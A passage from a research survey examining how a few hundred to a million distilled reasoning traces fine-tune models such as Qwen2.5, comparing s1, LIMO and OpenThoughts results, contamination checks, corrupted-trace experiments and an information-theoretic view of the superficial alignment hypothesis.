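These models also seem to differ from R1 mainly in reliability. LIMO solved about 88% of the AIME24 problems at least once in eight attempts, close to R1's 90%, although its average accuracy was 25 points lower. Adding data beyond 2,000 examples did not increase the share of problems that a model solved at least once, which was 83% with both 2,000 and 10,000 examples. On this evidence, the later examples mostly made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve, which fits the idea of elicitation quite well. The evidence for elicitation is weaker for the first 2,000 examples, because the starting model had solved only a third of the problems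 in eight attempts.

Fine-tuning on more traces did not overcome every limit. OpenThinker2-32B, which started from the same Qwen model and trained on about a million examples, scored 64.6% on the hard problems and zero on the extremely hard ones. R1 scored 78.1% and 9.4%, and STILL-3, which could run Python code, scored 72.9% and 25.0%. Sun and colleagues describe accuracy on hard problems as rising with the logarithm of dataset size until it levels off near 65%, but that ceiling depends heavily on one model. OpenThinker-32B, trained on 114,000 examples, scored 47.9% on hard problems, no better than Sun and colleagues' model trained on 5,000, so a dataset's composition can matter as much as its size.

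Their results also cast doubt on the need for elaborate selection of examples. The 1,000 examples behind their 55.7% were long R1 traces spread evenly over mathematical topics, not chosen for being especially difficult or well written. In the same test, s1.1 scored 56.3% and LIMO 53.8%. The team also tried the unfair advantage of training on the questions most similar to AIME24's hard problems. This raised accuracy on those problems by about 5 points, less than doubling the ordinary set to 2,000 did. Using long traces may itself have been partly a form of selection, since s1 and LIMO also favoured them.

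### From a thousand examples to a million

The largest test of dataset size comes from OpenThoughts, a project that builds public training data for reasoning models. Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions and teachers, then assembled 1.2 million examples in mathematics, coding and science. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the full dataset and on samples from it:

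| Test | Before training | 12,000 examples | 100,000 | 1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 15.0% | 34.0% | 54.3% | 69.0% |
| MATH500 | 70.8% | 84.0% | 89.0% | 90.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 24.6% | 45.6% | 51.0% | 53.7% |
| LiveCodeBench, 2023–24 (coding) | 36.2% | 40.7% | 43.7% | 64.5% |

Each set is a sample of the next, so the recipe and teacher stay the same across the table, but the team adjusted training settings such as the learning rate for each size. They averaged ten runs on AIME24, and the 35-point gain between 12,000 and 1.2 million examples is far too large to be noise. On the 2025 exam, which they held out while designing the dataset, accuracy rose from 8.0% before training to 41.0% with 100,000 examples and 53.3% with 1.2 million.

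Accuracy on MATH500 had almost stopped improving by 100,000 examples, and accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, barely improved with more data. Accuracy on a narrow task can level off much sooner. Guha and colleagues trained models to classify the political direction of US Supreme Court opinions and got 82.0% accuracy with about 4,000 traces and 82.8% with about 7,400. Both models beat their teacher, R1, which scored 73.9%.

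Guha and colleagues also compared their data with the LIMO and s1.1 sets on the same 7-billion-parameter model, and report that it did better across dataset sizes and benchmarks. Independent tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues give some idea of the gap. On AIME24, averaged over ten runs, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 12.3%, the version trained on s1.1's 1,000 examples scored 19.0%, OpenThinker scored 30.5% with 114,000 examples, and OpenThinker2 scored 53.0% with about a million. A thousand examples helped this model much less than its 32-billion-parameter counterpart.

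Despite its larger training set, OpenThinker2 did worse than OpenThinker on three of the six benchmarks, including MATH500, where it scored 81.6% against 88.3%. Hochlehnert and colleagues suspect that its designers fitted the training data too closely to the benchmarks they were tracking.

Comparing successive OpenThinker models also doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, because their training recipes changed. OpenThinker3 used only about a fifth more data than OpenThinker2, yet it scored 53.3% on the 2025 AIME, up from 38.7%. The team had also changed how it selected questions, collected up to 16 answers to each, and used QwQ-32B as the teacher. In a comparison at a fixed dataset size, replacing R1 with QwQ-32B as the mathematics teacher raised the average mathematics score from 64.8% to 71.6%.

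Models trained on the larger datasets were less safe. On a benchmark of 400 harmful requests, GPT-4o rated 14.5% of the starting model's responses as fully harmful, compared with 36.8% for OpenThinker, 42.8% for OpenThinker2 and 55.5% for OpenThinker3. The increase can't be attributed to size alone because the recipes also changed, but OpenThinker3's dataset contained no examples meant to preserve safe behaviour.

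### LIMO's win over a larger dataset

Ye and colleagues report a result that seems to contradict all this. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 50.2% on AIME24 after they fine-tuned it on OpenThoughts-114k, the dataset behind the first OpenThinker models. LIMO scored 63.3% with 800 examples, about 140 times fewer.

The OpenThoughts team's model, OpenThinker-32B, was built from the same starting model and dataset and did much better. Sun and colleagues quote its published score of 66.0%. In their own tests, it scored 64.2% and LIMO scored 53.8%, although they probably tested LIMO's earlier release.

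Noise on AIME24 is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, which also appears on larger tests. Ye and colleagues' version scored 80.6% on MATH500, against the 90.6% published for OpenThinker-32B. On GPQA Diamond, the published score was 61.6%, but their version scored 42.9%, below the 48.0% they measured for the model before any fine-tuning. The way they trained or tested their version probably lowered its scores. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence that 800 good examples beat 114,000 ordinary ones.

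### More tasks or more attempts

*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why some datasets stop being useful as they grow. It extended the OpenThoughts project to AI agents, which complete tasks by running commands on a computer and reacting to the results. Each training example was a record of a teacher model working through one task.

The team first enlarged their dataset by recording more attempts at the same tasks, but performance levelled off between 31,600 and 100,000 examples. They then had a language model rewrite 997 of the tasks into more than 21,000 versions, for example by adding constraints. With this more varied set, performance kept improving up to 100,000 examples. Their fine-tuned Qwen3-32B gained 7.7 points on a sample of SWE-Bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, reaching 55.7%. It gained 5.0 points on Terminal-Bench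 2.0, a set of varied command-line tasks, reaching 26.2%.

This fits Zhou and colleagues' explanation that scores in LIMA's size test stayed flat because the data lacked variety. But more variety did not always help. Drawing tasks from 16 sources gave worse results than using the best four or eight, probably because the additional sources were poorer. In the earlier OpenThoughts experiments on mathematics, many different answers to the same question could be as useful as new questions.

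Reinforcement learning can replace some of the extra examples. In Raoof and colleagues' tests, an 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples and then trained with reinforcement learning on 5,000 tasks averaged 27.9% across seven benchmarks. A model of the same size fine-tuned on 100,000 examples, without reinforcement learning, averaged 27.4%. Reinforcement learning alone barely improved the starting model, which suggests that initial demonstrations were still necessary.

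## What do the few examples teach, and what must the model already have?

A few hundred worked solutions help a large, recent model far more than a small or older one, so their effect depends heavily on what the model learned earlier. The solutions can contain many mistakes and still be useful. They seem to teach the procedure of trying an approach, checking it and going back if it fails.

### The same examples in different models

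Ye and colleagues fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter models on LIMO's 800 examples. The models share an architecture, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had better pretraining data than the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, particularly in mathematics and code. The newer model scored 63.3% on AIME24, against 9.2% for the older one, and 95.6% on MATH500, against 65.2%. Model size also mattered, as AIME24 scores across the Qwen2.5 family after the same training ranged from 2.5% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 68.3% for the 72-billion one.

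These results fit the LIMO hypothesis, but they don't show how much the examples added to each model. Ye and colleagues give a score before training only for Qwen2.5-32B, and some of the differences must have existed already. The two 32-billion-parameter models had also each had their own post-training, so pretraining may not account for the whole gap.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, compared eight models before and after fine-tuning on 17,000 of R1's traces. Seven improved noticeably, though by very different amounts. The team also gave the original models many attempts at each problem, counting it as solved if any attempt was right. Fine-tuning raised scores about as much as allowing the original models 2 to 16 attempts. Llama-3.1-8B solved fewer than 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, and fine-tuning barely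 improved it. This is the expected result if fine-tuning elicits existing ability, since the model had little to elicit.

Very small models may gain nothing from long traces. In *MI-Distillation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions than from long ones, while at 7 billion the long ones were slightly better. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) suggests that one reason is that reinforcement learning trains the teachers to solve problems, not to produce traces that a small model can easily learn from. Lan and colleagues got better results with teachers made by blending the weights of a reasoning model with those of an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Their 3-billion-parameter students usually learned most from a blended teacher with traces of intermediate length.

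But trace length can't be the whole problem. In *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained students with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters on about 1,000 to 2,300 solutions from blended teachers. In 41 of 54 settings, the students did worse on MATH500 problems than before training. Even when the teachers gave only short answers, the students got worse in six of nine teacher-student combinations.

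### Had Qwen2.5 already seen the test problems?

If a model saw the test problems during pretraining, its "latent" ability could partly be memory. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, checked this by giving models the first 60% of each problem's text and counting how often they reproduced the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
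| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete MATH500 problems. On LiveMathBench, which appeared after the model's release, the figure was 2.0%. Qwen2.5's pretraining data almost certainly included many of the older problems, some probably with their solutions.

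Memorised answers can also make training look more effective than it is. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, and its MATH500 score still rose markedly. The same training did little for Llama. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which neither model could have seen, only correct rewards produced steady gains. The researchers conclude that random rewards had mostly helped Qwen to retrieve answers it had memorised. Supervised fine-tuning on a few examples could have a similar effect.

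Memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the gains in s1 and LIMO. The 7-billion-parameter models could complete only four to six of the 30 AIME24 problems, while LIMO's training added about 14 correct answers. A 32-billion-parameter model may have memorised more, but Wu and colleagues did not test one in this comparison. Newer problems provide better evidence. Ye and colleagues built tests from recent Chinese exams to limit contamination, and LIMO's training raised the score on the 2024 national high-school league from 27.3% to 84.2%. The s1.1 model also solved half of the 2025 AIME, which took place after Qwen2.5's release. Contamination is therefore a good reason to distrust the exact scores on MATH500 and AIME24, but it gives much less reason to doubt that the models improved.

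### Wrong answers and scrambled steps

Only 53.6% of s1's training solutions were correct, according to the s1 team's grading. If the examples worked by teaching mathematical facts, that many errors should have seriously hurt the model's performance.

Li and colleagues tested this directly by damaging 4,618 correct traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early Qwen reasoning model, in different ways before training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them. Some changes affected the content of the steps, by replacing digits with random ones, removing sentences containing words such as "wait", or substituting traces that had reached a wrong answer. Other changes left each step intact but broke the connections between steps, by shuffling them, deleting them or swapping in steps from other problems. The average below covers AIME24, MATH500 and two other sets of competition problems.

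| Training traces | AIME24 | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Correct and undamaged | 40.0% | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers | 30.0% | 63.1% |
| Half of digits random | 36.7% | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits random | 30.0% | 62.0% |
| All digits random | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| All "wait"-type sentences removed | 33.3% | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 23.3% | 56.1% |
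| All reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 13.3% | 49.5% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 10.0% | 44.5% |

Shuffling every step eliminated the average gain, and the other two structural changes left the model worse than before training. The models still imitated the style of careful reasoning. After training on shuffled traces, more than 92% of responses opened with a word such as "Alternatively" or "Wait", even though there was nothing yet to reconsider.

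Li and colleagues conclude that structure matters and that the content of individual steps has "minimal impact". The second claim is too strong, because undamaged traces raised the average by 9.6 points and wrong answers removed 3.2 points, a third of that gain. The contrast between structure and content also depends on how many steps are altered. When the team shuffled, deleted or replaced only a third of the steps, the average stayed between 62.3% and 63.7%, about the same as with wrong answers.

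In a larger experiment, training on wrong answers did even less harm. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, had a small Qwen model answer 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, then sorted the results into 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. Across several student models, training on only the incorrect traces produced 94.7% of the mathematics gain that the correct ones did. The students even improved on the problems whose incorrect solutions they were trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base went from about 13% to 34.6% on these, close to the 36.4% it reached on the other set's problems after training on correct traces.

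In another test, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base only on 444 problems that it could already solve at least seven times out of eight. It improved on other problems about as much as it did after training on 3,000 random ones. Learning new facts about particular problems is very unlikely to explain this gain. But the researchers sampled many traces for each problem, tens of thousands in total, so the result is more relevant to training on few problems than to training on small datasets. Their traces were also much shorter than s1's, averaging about 1,300 tokens.

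Errors do more harm when they pervade the training data. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, planted errors in short school mathematics solutions from GSM8K and carried each error through to the end. They then fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, on various mixtures of sound and corrupted solutions. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. Average accuracy fell from 43.6% with sound solutions to 13.8% when every solution was corrupted. Performance also collapsed in Li and colleagues' test with all digits random. A long trace with a wrong final answer probably still contains many sound steps, whereas the short, corrupted GSM8K solutions had few left.

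Misra and colleagues then trained the damaged models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems, which brought nearly all of them back to about 60%. They also fine-tuned a model on eight three-line examples that were laid out like solutions but contained false arithmetic, such as giving 26 as the sum of 655 and 115. After reinforcement learning, this model reached 69.3%, compared with 60.7% for the model fine-tuned on correct GSM8K solutions and 35.0% for one with no fine-tuning.

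In this case the examples taught only a format, and the rest came from reinforcement learning. The exact ranking may not be reliable, since eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%, and there is no obvious reason why false sums should work better. The eight examples also can't replace the thousands of problems the model practised on afterwards. s1 and LIMO had no such second stage, so more of their improvement had to come from the examples.

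### Is checking and backtracking a format?

The long traces teach more than the tone and layout of an answer. Li and colleagues kept most of the gain when they removed the typical words of self-correction, but lost it when they shuffled the steps and left those words in place. The useful part is the order of the steps, in which each check responds to something earlier.

Kim and colleagues found the same separation inside very small models. They identified a few directions in the weight changes that their students shared after training on long traces. Removing these directions cut words such as "wait" to between 0.2% and 10% of their previous rate and left short, complete solutions. The hesitation had not made the students more accurate. Removing random directions of similar strength often had nearly the same effect, so the shared directions may not be specifically responsible for the hesitation.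 Still, the finding shows that a model can learn the style of reasoning without becoming more accurate.

In larger models, the reasoning behaviour and better performance appear together. In *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a base model on fewer than 920 examples, and it outperformed models trained with reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. It also more often tried several approaches to a problem and commented on its own progress. Unlike the model used in s1 and LIMO, theirs had no earlier post-training, so a small dataset can evidently work without it.

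Whether this is a new skill depends partly on how often the model did it before training. Li and colleagues found almost no self-correction words in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's original answers. After training on long traces, the model used an average of 261 per AIME24 problem, and its answers grew from 825 tokens to 15,902. Training on short worked solutions from NuminaMATH instead lowered its MATH500 score from 84.8% to 70.4%, so training on more mathematics was not enough to help.

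*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes a scale that is more useful than sorting behaviours into old and new. Training can make a common behaviour more reliable, amplify one that is rare but within reach, find one that the model would not reach without a search, or, at the far end, produce one that requires new information or tools. The s1 and LIMO results probably belong in the second group. The starting model hardly ever reasoned at length, but it could sometimes reach the right answers, and it already knew the algebra and geometry it needed. Learning to combine familiar steps into a reliable method is a new skill in the ordinary sense, though it depends almost entirely on older ones.

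Chen and colleagues tried to answer this question by examining which part of a model has to change. A language model processes text through many layers, and a final output layer turns the result into a probability for each possible next token. The researchers call knowledge superficial if a base model can acquire it when only the output layer is changed. They froze the other layers of the Llama-2 base models and trained the output layer to match the probabilities of Llama-2-Chat.

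This was enough to eliminate harmful responses on their safety test. On school mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 14.0%, about halfway between its starting score and the chat version's. Averaged across two model sizes, the gain was 58% of the chat version's. Chen and colleagues attribute the rest to reasoning and the use of context, and conclude that alignment is not entirely superficial.

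### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid the words "knowledge" and "format" altogether. They ask how much information someone has to add to a model before it does a task well. Let T be a task, such as solving school mathematics problems, and δ (delta) a target score. A program P is a string of bits, and θ (theta) stands for the model's weights, which the program can use without their counting towards its length. The task's complexity, given the model, is then:

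C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ }

C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score with the help of the model θ, and C(T_δ) is the length of the shortest program that reaches it without a model. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks have a high C(T_δ) but a low C(T_δ | θ) when θ is a pretrained model.

The definition allows several kinds of evidence to be compared by program length. A program can contain a prompt, like URIAL's, training examples on which it fine-tunes the model when it runs, as with LIMA, or changes to the weights. Prompts gave the shortest useful programs, training examples did best at medium lengths, and weight changes made up the longest programs.

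On GSM8K, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, brought one of the models, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. A program of 151 kilobytes, nearly 280 times as long, brought it to 78.4%. In the shortest methods, the Python code alone takes about 2,800 to 3,700 bits, which leaves at most about 190 of the 545 bytes for everything else. The researchers use the model itself to compress any text in the program, so text the model predicts well takes up very little space.

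Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these figures to reply to Raghavendra and colleagues, who had shown that accuracy keeps rising well beyond a few examples. They accept the result but deny that it refutes the hypothesis. A model may need little information to reach a good score but much more to gain the last few points, which is why their definition includes a target score. Even their longest programs could not improve much on 78.4%, so reaching the maximum may take far more information. The reply is fair, but they don't specify how long a "short" program may be or how high a "high" score must be, so it is hard to say what result would count against the hypothesis.

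Their answer to Chen and colleagues is more convincing. Retraining only the output layer produced programs that were longer and less accurate than the alternatives, so its failure to recover all of the mathematical gain is weak evidence of how much information the task needs. They also see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what one layer can extract. The two teams are measuring different things. A short prompt can change what happens in every layer of a model, so an adaptation can be deep in Chen and colleagues' sense and still take very few bits.

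The most important result for s1 and LIMO is that post-training greatly shortened the programs needed for good scores. Pretraining made such scores possible, but often only with long programs. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best GSM8K score of 67.6%, and the smaller SmolLM3 stopped improving only at about 6.2 gigabytes. With the post-trained versions of both models, programs longer than 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) scored almost no better. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than make existing ability easier to reach.

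The researchers acknowledge that part of the effect may come from GSM8K training problems in both models' post-training data. But if the general pattern holds, it helps explain why so few examples were enough for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already had extensive post-training.

No procedure can compute the true minimum program length, so every figure is an upper bound. The researchers also couldn't estimate how long a program would need to be without a model, and they assume, very plausibly, that it would be enormous. A program's length also doesn't include the work of finding it. For GSM8K, they searched many settings and drew on a collection of 395,000 training examples.

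The tasks were also much easier than those of s1 and LIMO: school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and following simple instructions. Nobody has published a comparable curve for AIME problems. Even if each of the 4.7 million tokens in s1's training set compressed to one bit, the set would be almost 600 kilobytes, about a thousand times the size of the short GSM8K program.
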